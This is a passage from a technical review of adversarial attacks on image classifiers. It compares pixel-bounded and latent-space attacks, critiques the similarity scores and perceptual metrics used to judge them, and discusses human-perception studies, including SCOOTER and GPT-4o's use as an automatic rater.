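| ViT-B | Same model | 74.1% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B | Other three | 83.9% | 75.1% | 62.7% | 67.0% |

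PGD and the latent attack are almost equally effective on the model they were built for. The latent attack transfers better than PGD in all three cases, although FGSM transfers best from ViT-B. For examples built on ConvNeXt, Zheng reports an average accuracy of 54.0% under PGD over all four models, but the four results in that row average 40.3%, so the printed average makes PGD look weaker than it was.

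The latent attack may transfer better because it searches in latent space, as Zheng believes, or because it changes the images more. The pixel attacks had to stay within 10 levels and the latent attack didn't, so success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The SDM score

Zheng proposes a score, the Similarity-Delta Measure (SDM), to account for the size of the change. It combines the relative loss of accuracy, ΔAcc, with the relative loss of SSIM, ΔS:

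- ΔAcc = (Acc_M − Acc) / Acc_M
- ΔS = (S_M − S) / S_M
- SDM = log(1 − (1 − γ) · ΔAcc) / (ΔS + ε)

Acc and S are the accuracy and average SSIM after the attack, and Acc_M and S_M are their baselines. The constants γ and ε only prevent a logarithm of zero and a division by zero, so this ε is unrelated to perturbation size.

Zheng derives the formula by assuming that as accuracy approaches zero, reducing it further requires a larger loss of similarity. If the gain in ΔAcc per unit of ΔS is K(1 − ΔAcc), then K = −log(1 − ΔAcc)/ΔS, and SDM is an estimate of K. A high score means that the attack reduced accuracy a lot relative to the similarity it lost. The published formula lacks the minus sign and would give negative scores, but the reported scores are positive.

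The problem is that the baseline S_M differs between the two attacks. For the latent attack, it is the average SSIM between the originals and their unattacked reconstructions. For pixel attacks, Zheng sets it to 1. The latent attack's score therefore leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error, while a pixel attack's score includes every change from the original. Suppose reconstruction alone gives an SSIM of 0.84, and the final images of both attacks score 0.80. Then ΔS is 0.20 for the pixel attack but only 0.048 for the latent attack. If both attacks reduce accuracy equally, the latent attack's SDM is about four times as high, although its images are no closer to the originals.

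Zheng reports that the latent attack's SDM is about ten times that of traditional attacks. We can work backwards from the scores to estimate how much of this gap comes from the baseline. With natural logarithms, γ = 0.001 and the accuracies above, the PGD scores imply an SSIM between 0.75 and 0.81. The latent scores imply that the attack reduced the reconstructions' SSIM by 2.2% to 2.5%. Shaar and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.84 for reconstructions from a similar Stable Diffusion autoencoder. If Zheng's reconstructions were about as good, the latent images would have had an SSIM of about 0.82 with the originals. The last column uses that value to recompute the latent scores with S_M = 1, the baseline used for the pixel attacks.

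| Model | PGD, reported | Latent, reported | Latent, with PGD's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 22.5 | 153.8 | About 20 |
| FocalNet | 14.8 | 149.8 | About 19 |
| ViT-B | 21.7 | 225.3 | About 31 |

With the same baseline, the latent attack is slightly behind on one model and moderately ahead on the other two. These are rough estimates, and better reconstructions would raise them. But most of the tenfold advantage probably comes from the baseline.

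The paper also gives two values for γ, 0.001 where it defines SDM and 0.999 where it describes the experiments. For an attack with ΔAcc = 0.98, the score is about 3,900 times as large with 0.001 as with 0.999. The reported scores fit only 0.001. With 0.999, PGD could score 22.5 only if its noise lowered SSIM by less than 0.005%, which is not credible for noise of up to 10 levels.

Zheng concedes that comparing SDM between the two kinds of attack is unfair because traditional attacks were not designed to keep similarity high, but still takes the gap as some evidence of superiority. SDM makes more sense for comparing two latent attacks that use the same autoencoder, because their images share reconstruction error. Even then, Zheng found the score unstable when ΔAcc was below 0.6 or above 0.995.

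### The Latent Transfer Attack in pixels

Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack penalises pixel changes beyond a budget of 16/255. The penalty is 10 times the average excess over all pixel values, with pixels on a 0–1 scale. If every value exceeded the budget by 4/255, the penalty would be about 0.16. The attack can offset that by lowering the surrogate's probability for the right label by about 15%, for example from 0.50 to 0.43, so the penalty only weakly enforces the budget.

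The reported PSNR confirms that it doesn't. For examples built on ResNet-50, the average is 22.26 dB, so

RMS = 255 / 10^(22.26/20) ≈ 19.7 levels.

A hard bound of 16/255 would keep the RMS change to every image at or below 16 levels, and so its PSNR at or above 24.0 dB. If Shaar and colleagues averaged PSNR over images, 19.7 is a lower bound on the average RMS, because the RMS calculated from an average PSNR can't exceed the average RMS. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how they computed PSNR. This calculation assumes the usual formula, with the original photograph as the reference.

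Much of the change comes from the autoencoder. Images that Shaar and colleagues encoded and decoded without an attack had a PSNR of 25.98 dB, which is an RMS error of about 12.8 levels. If the attack's change is unrelated to the reconstruction error, the squares of their RMS values add, and the attack contributes about √(19.7² − 12.8²) ≈ 15 levels. The attack might therefore just fit within 16 levels RMS when measured from the unattacked reconstruction, though single pixels could exceed 16/255.

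The table compares the attack with three others, all built on ResNet-50. P2FA and GI-FGSM search pixel space, while DiffAttack edits the image with a diffusion model. Success is the average over nine models, including the surrogate, and the RMS values are calculated from PSNR. The last column comes from a user study.

| Attack | Success | PSNR | RMS in levels | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Judged original |
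|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 11.5 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 25.86 | 13.0 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 17.4 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 19.7 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 19.0% |

P2FA makes the smallest change by PSNR and SSIM, but the largest by FID. The Latent Transfer Attack makes the largest change by PSNR and almost ties with P2FA on LPIPS. The metrics disagree partly because the latent attack's changes are mostly smooth. Shaar and colleagues split each perturbation into fine and coarse patterns, and found that the latent attack's perturbations had a far larger share of their energy in coarse patterns than the pixel attacks' did. Coarse changes lower PSNR but disturb local structure less than fine ones do.

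In the user study, eight participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was original or modified. The set included 50 images from each attack and 50 clean photographs. Participants judged the clean photographs original 91.5% of the time, and they spotted the latent attack's images about as often as GI-FGSM's. P2FA's images had the best PSNR of the four attacks but were the easiest to spot. Shaar and colleagues call the study small and treat its results as a directional signal. The study also included no unattacked reconstructions, so we can't tell how often people noticed changes made by the autoencoder rather than by the attack.

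The pixel budgets of the rival attacks are also uncertain, because Shaar and colleagues ran the published code with "recommended hyperparameters" and don't list a value of ε. All the pixel-space attacks have PSNRs above 24.0 dB, which is consistent with a bound of 16/255. ILPD has the lowest, at 25.01 dB or about 14.3 levels, so its bound can't have been the common 8/255.

The latent attack's lead in success rate is harder to interpret when PSNR is considered too. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beats the best pixel attack by 6.5 percentage points but makes an RMS change about 70% larger. P2FA transfers better than the latent attack to all four other convolutional networks, though only barely to one of them, and the latent attack's advantage comes from vision transformers, a different kind of network. It fools one of these, ViT-B/16, on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best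 pixel attack. Its largest average lead is with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where its success rate is 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for ILPD. But its PSNR there is only 18.75 dB, which corresponds to an RMS change of about 29 levels, roughly twice ILPD's.

Shaar and colleagues also ran the attack with some of its parts removed. These results come from examples built on ResNet-50.

| Version | Success | PSNR | LPIPS |
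|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only, no attack | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.118 |
| Latent search only | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.369 |
| With the pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 | 0.363 |
| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.204 |
| With the penalty and smoothing | 81.9% | 23.09 | 0.203 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 |

Smoothing blurs the latent change every 10 steps, and the full attack also averages its loss over random resizing and cropping. The pixel penalty barely affects PSNR or success, while smoothing has a large effect on both. P2FA succeeds slightly more often than the two gentlest versions and has a smaller RMS change (11.5 levels, compared with about 18), so it is better by PSNR. Its LPIPS distance is larger, so neither is clearly better by that measure.

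Shaar and colleagues then varied the budget from 4/255 to 32/255, and success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%. They conclude that smaller budgets can give comparable transfer. But the autoencoder alone changes images by 12.8 levels RMS, so the attack can't have kept its images within 4/255 of the originals. PGD at 4/255 does keep its images that close, so it would be a mistake to compare the two attacks' success rates just because both papers write ε = 4/255.

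### A latent bound measured by FID

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without access to the target model's gradients. It sends candidate images to the target and uses the probabilities the target returns. Like DiffAttack, it inverts a photograph over 5 of 20 diffusion steps. It then changes the latent code once before the first denoising step and once after each step. Each change has its own search of up to 60 queries and its own ℓ∞ bound, normally 0.1.

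That bound limits each change separately, so the total can be larger, and the denoising between changes reshapes it. With this usual alternation of changes and denoising, ResNet-50 kept 21.8% accuracy. It kept 34.5% when Chen, Cheng and colleagues instead made all the changes at the start, within a single bound of 0.1 and with the same number of queries. So even for one attack on one model, a latent bound of 0.1 can apply either to each change or to their total.

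Raising the bound from 0.02 to 0.1 cut average accuracy on two models from 78.9% to 22.4%, while FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. Bounds above 0.1 gave no further gain.

These numbers could mean that the attack becomes much stronger with almost no loss of image quality. The clean images have an FID of 57.8, so the attack at 0.1 adds only about 2 points. ACA, the earlier diffusion attack with the best FID, scores 64.8. FID has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 between runs, so the small increase is real.

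They could also mean that FID misses much of what happens to individual images. The supplement gives per-image measures for several attacks, including this one at a bound of 0.1:

| Attack | FID | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues, bound 0.1 | 59.4 | 23.25 | 0.108 |
| ACA | 64.8 | 17.96 | 0.386 |
| DiffAttack | 65.4 | 22.51 | 0.143 |
| NatADiff | 66.1 | 9.06 | 0.738 |
| APA-GC | 72.0 | 21.09 | 0.220 |

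ACA, DiffAttack and NatADiff have almost the same FID, but their LPIPS distances differ by a factor of five. NatADiff generates a new image of the same class instead of editing the photograph, yet its FID is lower than that of APA-GC, which keeps the photograph's layout. A low FID therefore means that a set of images looks realistic as a whole, even if the attack has changed every picture completely.

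The per-image results cover only the bound of 0.1, so they can't show which reading of the sweep is right. A PSNR of 23.25 dB corresponds to about 17.5 levels RMS, more than PGD could produce at 16/255. But most of that distance may come from inverting and reconstructing the photograph. A much weaker version of the attack, which left average accuracy at 79.6%, had a PSNR of 24.48 dB, or about 15.2 levels. This suggests that the stronger attack adds little pixel distance, which favours the first reading. Measuring PSNR and LPIPS at every bound, including 0, would show directly which reading is right.

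FID may also exaggerate the damage from pixel attacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report an FID of 94.0 for PI-FGSM, a pixel-bounded attack. Some of that score comes from visible noise, but some may come from the effect Zheng describes, since noise that fools other classifiers can also disturb the Inception features. The supplement has no per-image measures for PI-FGSM that could separate the two causes.

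FID values from different papers are not comparable either. DiffAttack has an FID of 65.4 here and 49.0 in Shaar and colleagues' results. The two tests used different surrogates and images, and probably different reference sets. Clean photographs have an FID of 57.8 here, but would have an FID of 0 if the reference set were the same photographs.

### LPIPS as a bound

Scoring the finished images doesn't limit how much each attack changes them. Laidlaw and colleagues put a limit on the image itself with their perceptual threat model, which allows any change that people can't perceive. Formally, d*(x, x') must be at most ε*, where d* is how different the original image x and the attacked image x' look to people, and ε* is the threshold at which people notice a difference. This is narrower than allowing unrestricted attacks, which may make obvious changes as long as the image's true label stays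 the same.

Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS. In principle this puts pixel and latent attacks on equal terms, because the LPIPS bound alone determines which images are allowed, however the attack made them.

Their first attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), adapts PGD to this bound. The signs of the gradient no longer give the best small step. PPGD needs the step δ that most raises the loss while moving the LPIPS features by at most η, that is, with ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η. Here J is the Jacobian of φ with respect to the pixels. The solution is proportional to

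(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Multiplying by (JᵀJ)⁻¹ enlarges the step in directions that LPIPS hardly registers and shrinks it in directions that LPIPS registers strongly. Computing this exactly would take too long, so PPGD approximates it, then projects the image back inside the bound after each step.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty:

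maximise L(x') − λ · max(0, LPIPS(x, x') − ε).

This penalty has the same form as Shaar and colleagues' pixel penalty, but LPA enforces the bound. It starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by 10, up to 100, as long as the result is outside the bound. It then projects any image that is still outside back to the bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used a faster version of LPA to train classifiers, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five other kinds of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG (which perturbs the image in the frequency domain), spatial distortion and recolouring. The "all five" column counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. JPEG has no column of its own.

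| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| On ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubles the best accuracy against all five attacks, without training on any of them. This is good evidence that an LPIPS bound covers a wider range of changes than either pixel norm. However, perceptual training somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks is about 11 percentage points lower than that of training on those attacks directly. Every classifier fails almost completely against LPA.

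The result against LPA depends heavily on which network computes the distance. The table's figure uses AlexNet with a bound of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed LPIPS with the attacked classifier itself, a ResNet-50, and halved the bound to 0.25 because its distances are smaller. The classifier's accuracy was then 39.6% or 53.8%, depending on the projection method, compared with 4.2% or 2.4% under the AlexNet bound.

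One likely reason is that a classifier's output depends on its own features, so an attack that must keep those features nearly unchanged has difficulty changing the output. When the limit applies to AlexNet's features instead, the attack can search for changes that affect ResNet-50 but not AlexNet. Two papers could therefore both report LPA at a supposedly equivalent LPIPS bound and reach opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

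### Attacks on the metrics themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which attacks can fool. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily this happens. Each test case had a reference image and two distorted copies, and they kept only the 12,227 cases where all the human judges had agreed which copy was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer copy until the metric rated the other one as closer.

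Ghildyal and Liu found that FGSM, PGD and an attack that changes a single pixel all succeeded against every metric they tested, including LPIPS and older formulas such as SSIM. In one PGD example against LPIPS, the RMS change was about 2 levels. Spatial distortions built to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics, and transferred better when combined with PGD. Ghildyal and Liu compared metrics by whether each metric's choices flipped, because a 10% change in one metric's score isn't equivalent to a 10% change in another's.

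Newer metrics have the same weakness. DreamSim combines three large vision models that its developers tuned on human judgements. *LipSim* (2023) reports that DreamSim's agreement with people fell by half under an attack with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, and to zero at 2.0. On a 224 × 224 colour image, those bounds correspond to RMS changes of about 0.3 and 1.3 levels.

These experiments mostly show that a metric can assign too large a distance to an invisible change. The opposite error is more serious for an attack with an LPIPS bound, because a visible change with a small LPIPS distance would pass as imperceptible. Laidlaw and colleagues found some evidence of this error when people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's at the same bound of 0.5. LPA may have found visible changes to which AlexNet assigns too small a distance, but PPGD's changes may also have stayed further below the bound.

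A metric is safer for scoring images from attacks that never used it than as a constraint in an attack's optimization. Even an attack that never used the metric can disturb the metric's network by accident if that network is similar to the classifier under attack. If an attack used LPIPS in its loss or bound, a metric based on an unrelated network is a better check than LPIPS.

The main reply to this objection is to make the metrics robust. *LipSim* limits how fast its network's output can change, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small ℓ2 perturbations. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, argue that this guarantee costs too much agreement with people on ordinary images. They instead apply adversarial training to CLIP and DINO, two large vision models whose features work well as perceptual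 metrics. In the version they favour, the tuned encoder must give an attacked image nearly the same features that the original encoder gives the clean one:

minimise over φ: max ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

The table gives the share of image sets on which each metric chose the same image as people did, with and without an attack on the reference image.

| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 3 |
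|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP, robust | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO, robust | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Robust training improved the metrics even without an attack, although it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images. It also helped against ℓ2 attacks, which Croce and colleagues had not used in training. The improvement was much smaller on a second dataset, made of small distorted patches. There the robust CLIP metric agreed with people 74.1% of the time without an attack, but only 20.3% under the ℓ∞ attack and 16.5% under the ℓ2 attack.

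All these tests use small perturbations. An ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 limits the RMS change to 4 levels, and an ℓ2 bound of 3 on a 224 × 224 colour image limits it to about 2. The latent attacks of Shaar and colleagues and of Chen, Cheng and colleagues changed images by roughly 17 to 29 levels, so a metric that resists small pixel noise may still misjudge their images.

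## Matching attacks by human judgement

Pixel and latent bounds have no common unit, and automatic metrics often disagree about which attack changes an image more. Experimenters can instead match attacks by how often people notice the changes. They run each attack at several settings, show the images to viewers, and compare success rates at settings where viewers notice the changes equally often. Suppose viewers notice changes in 30% of PGD's images at 6/255 and in 30% of a latent attack's images after 20 steps. If PGD fools the classifier on 70% of images at these settings and the latent attack on 50%, PGD is the stronger attack at that level of visibility.

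The match depends on which question viewers answer:

- Does the image look modified? Viewers see the attacked image alone, like a moderator checking an upload.
- Does it look different from the original? Viewers see both images, so they can catch changes that would look natural on their own.
- Does it keep its label? Viewers say what the image shows, or whether its meaning has changed.

Human judges can be asked whether an image looks modified, whether it keeps its label, and whether it visibly differs from the original. Two attacks that match on one of these questions can be far apart on another. An attack that turns a red car into a realistic blue one may produce an image that looks unmodified and keeps its label, but anyone who has the original will see the difference. Faint grain can make a photograph of a car look modified while the car remains easy to recognize. Redrawing a handwritten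 3 as a neat 8 changes the label without making the image look modified.

### The ε at which people notice pixel noise

At PGD's usual bound of 8/255, people can often see the noise. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people recruited online whether bird photographs were perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one clean and the others attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They almost always missed the smallest perturbation, but spotted most of the images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The survey made the noise easier to spot than usual, because participants first studied examples and then saw every bird in all five versions. Redgrave and Czajka don't name the attack they used.

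Other studies used different images and tasks. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared attacked images with their originals. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) uses noise to protect face photographs from image generators that learn a person's appearance from a few pictures. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text.

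| Images | Viewers' task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Judge one image | Most noticed at 4/255, over 80% at 8/255 |
| Faces | Identify the perturbed image | Chance level at 4/255 |
| People in various poses | Rate a pair from 1 (similar) to 3 (annoying difference) | Average below 2 up to 8/255, above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255 |
| M-Attack-V2's images | Judge one image | 27.4% noticed at 8/255, 42% at 16/255 |

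At 8/255, viewers noticed over 80% of the attacked birds but only 27.4% of M-Attack-V2's images. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of this gap comes from the attacks, but another experiment compared four attacks at the same ε, 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's, and about 30% each for M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor. The experimenters told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, so the four rates had to average about 50%. The rates therefore show which attacks stand out most, not how many images would pass as clean. They also show that giving attacks the same ε doesn't make them equally visible, even when all of them are pixel-bounded.

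Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, collected ratings from 127 people on attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, or about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. The ratings for one attack, SimBA-DCT, were very similar to those for the original images. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious overall, so measured visibility also depends on who the raters are.

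A different norm doesn't seem to solve this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm from ℓ0 to ℓ∞ matched human perception, and neither did SSIM or distances between a network's features. It also reports a survey of 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because other papers did.

On undefended models, a pixel attack can succeed at bounds where people can't see the perturbation. When Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack on the bird dataset at 1/255, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. No unrestricted attack could do noticeably better, so comparing attacks at low visibility requires a more robust target. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had only 34.6% accuracy before the attack but kept 27.8% at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255.

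### The SCOOTER study

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues test whether unrestricted attacks meet the third condition of their definition, that the change doesn't stand out. They used a robust target, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. They picked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly with high confidence, leaving out any with watermarks, filters or more than one labelled object.

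The study used six attacks, with settings taken from the original papers or code. Three change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift, Bhattad and colleagues' learned recolouring, and Natural Color Fool (NCF), which recolours each region of a photograph using realistic colour distributions from another dataset. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models.

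Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, and each attack had between 50 and 74 raters. They saw one image at a time and rated it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attacked images had all fooled the model. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and a test of spotting modified images, and six attention checks screened out careless raters. Participants didn't name the objects or compare images with their originals, so the study measures only whether an image looks modified.

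*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier plan to use a slider from −100 to +100 and 690 raters per attack. After the first three experiments, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters for each attack. The groups' average ratings had a standard deviation of less than 0.04, so the researchers settled on 50 raters for the remaining attacks.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

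Most user studies test whether two groups differ, but showing that an attack is invisible requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Suppose a small study finds that real photographs score 0.5 points higher than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval, −0.28 to 1.28, includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could easily be a full point. With very few raters, a study would find no significant difference for almost any attack.

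Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points. The gap is

Δ = average rating of real images − average rating of attacked images.

The procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that Δ is below −0.2 and the other to reject that it is above 0.2. An attack passes only if both tests reject at the 5% level, which means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail because its 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16. A larger study that found a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03 would pass, even though that gap differs significantly from zero.

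The margin is based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied across the same random groups of raters. In the experiment with the widest range, that average ran from 0.75 to 1.11, up to about 0.19 from the overall average of 0.92. The margin doesn't show how large a gap would make a moderator suspicious.

### All six attacks were visible

The table lists the attacks from the smallest gap to the largest. The success rate is the share of the 2,966 photographs on which the attack fooled the model.

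| Attack | Success | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Learned recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A small study can fail this test for lack of data even when a change isn't visible, but here the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. NCF fooled the model most often but was the easiest to spot, while AdvPP was the hardest to spot and rarely fooled the model.

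The appendix adds a seventh study, with 50 more raters, on the style attack by Liu, Zhang and Zhang. The attack's images were built on other models, and only 108 (3.6%) fooled the robust ResNet-50 when transferred to it. Those images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the real photographs. The gap of 1.01 is slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but the style attack also failed the test.

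Each attack ran at only one setting, so the study doesn't show how often NCF would succeed if it were weakened until it was as hard to spot as AdvPP. At these settings, ACA and DiffAttack both did better than learned recolouring, fooling the model more often and with smaller gaps. But Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA could rank lower in a test that compared its images with the originals or checked whether they kept their labels.

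Ratings of real photographs also varied with the attack shown beside them. They averaged 0.59 in the AdvPP group and 0.72 in the ACA group, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other four. People seem to become less sure about real images when attacked ones are harder to spot. The AdvPP and ACA groups also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. Comparing ratings of the attacked images alone can therefore mislead. The hue shift looks slightly better than ACA by that measure, but ACA has the smaller gap between ratings of real and attacked images. Showing the same raters images from several attacks would reduce this problem.

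The choice of target may have made the attacks more visible. The ResNet-50 resists small perturbations and classified the original photographs confidently, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than usual. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason the recoloured images looked more extreme than the examples in the original papers.

To check whether their findings depend on attacking a robust model, the researchers counted how many of four ordinary classifiers each image also fooled. Within each attack, this count had almost no relation to how real the image looked, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. But every image came from an attack on the robust model, so the analysis can't show how real the images would look if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier instead.

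SCOOTER has no FGSM or PGD group, even in the appendix, so its results can't show how unrestricted attacks rank against those two. Combining them with Redgrave and Czajka's survey wouldn't provide that ranking either, because the two studies used different photographs, instructions and rating scales.

### Metrics and GPT-4o as substitutes for viewers

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, so a reliable automatic substitute would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues tested several. They ranked the six attacks on each of eight metrics, gave 5 points for first place down to 0 for last, and added up the points. Seven of the metrics compare whole sets of images. The eighth, TOPIQ, scores the quality of each attacked image by comparing it with its original.

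They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to rate every image on the scale used by the human raters. The last column of the table gives the share of attacked images it rated below zero.

| Attack | People's average | Metric points | GPT-4o's average | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 21 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
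| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| Learned recolouring | −1.67 | 19 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | 31 | −1.50 | 94.7% |

The combined metrics ranked NCF first by a wide margin, although people found its images the easiest to spot. Part of NCF's advantage may come from its success rate. Most of the metrics compare the real photographs with the images from successful attacks, and NCF had about 2,700 of these while AdvPP had 241. A Fréchet distance, the kind FID measures, tends to be too large when one set is small. NCF did have the lowest Fréchet distance, at 147, and AdvPP the highest, at 1,865. Comparing equal numbers of images made from the same photographs would show how much of the difference comes from image quality.

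Metrics that score each image separately don't have this problem, but they did poorly too. Fazlija and colleagues compared the scores from 15 of them, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with people's average rating of each image. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when a metric orders the images as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. TOPIQ did best on four of the six attacks, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 only for the hue shift, where it was 0.46. For learned recolouring it was −0.06.

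The low correlations are partly due to noise in the average human ratings. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average, so even a perfect metric could not have matched them closely. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with their average ratings was still only 0.10.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human judgement. They averaged the results for each attack and bound before computing the correlation, which cancelled out most of the noise in individual images. Their viewers also compared each image with its original, as LPIPS does, while SCOOTER's raters saw no original. LPIPS may therefore be useful for setting an attack's overall strength, even if it can't predict which individual images will look altered to people.

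Even a low LPIPS distance isn't evidence that people can't see a change. *RAID* (2025), which introduces a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It doesn't describe the perturbations as imperceptible at any of these bounds.

GPT-4o did better than the combined metrics. It rated 95.8% of real photographs above zero and flagged most images from five of the six attacks. But its average rating for AdvPP's images was positive, while people's was negative. Rating all 2,966 images for one attack would cost about $4.90, so GPT-4o is useful as a first screen. An attack it easily detects probably needs more work before a human study. However, an attack that GPT-4o misses may still be obvious to people, and results for a 2024 model may not hold for newer ones.

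### Pixel-bounded attacks in tests with viewers

Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to matching pixel-bounded attacks with other kinds by human judgement. Viewers saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same or different. They called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time. The study covered ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks, and the two LPIPS-bounded attacks, PPGD and LPA. Each attack was run at a small, medium and large bound, chosen so that different attacks at the same level were about equally noticeable.

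The medium bounds were then used to test classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under three of the attacks, with AutoAttack as the ℓ∞ attack.

| Classifier's training | ℓ∞ attack | Recolouring | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 55.7% | 37.5% | 4.6% |
| On recolouring | 0.2% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| On spatial distortion | 2.6% | 2.9% | 65.3% |

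Even when attacks are matched by visibility, their ranking depends on which attacks the classifier was trained on. Recolouring is more effective than the ℓ∞ attack against the classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks, but much less effective than the ℓ∞ attack against the classifier trained on recolouring. Testing only on a classifier trained with PGD examples therefore favours attacks that work differently from PGD.

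The match is also approximate. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible the changes were in images built to fool classifiers trained to resist the same attack. Changes may be easier or harder to notice in images built to fool other classifiers. None of the attacks searched the latent space of a generative model.

Human judgement also decided a 2021 competition on unrestricted attacks. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe three stages with 5,000 images each. In the first two, an automatic formula scored the entries:

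score = 100 × success rate × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2)).

L is the LPIPS distance, clipped to between 0.2 and 0.7. A distance of up to 0.2 therefore does not lower the score, and a distance of 0.7 or more reduces it to zero. The organisers added this term to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online.

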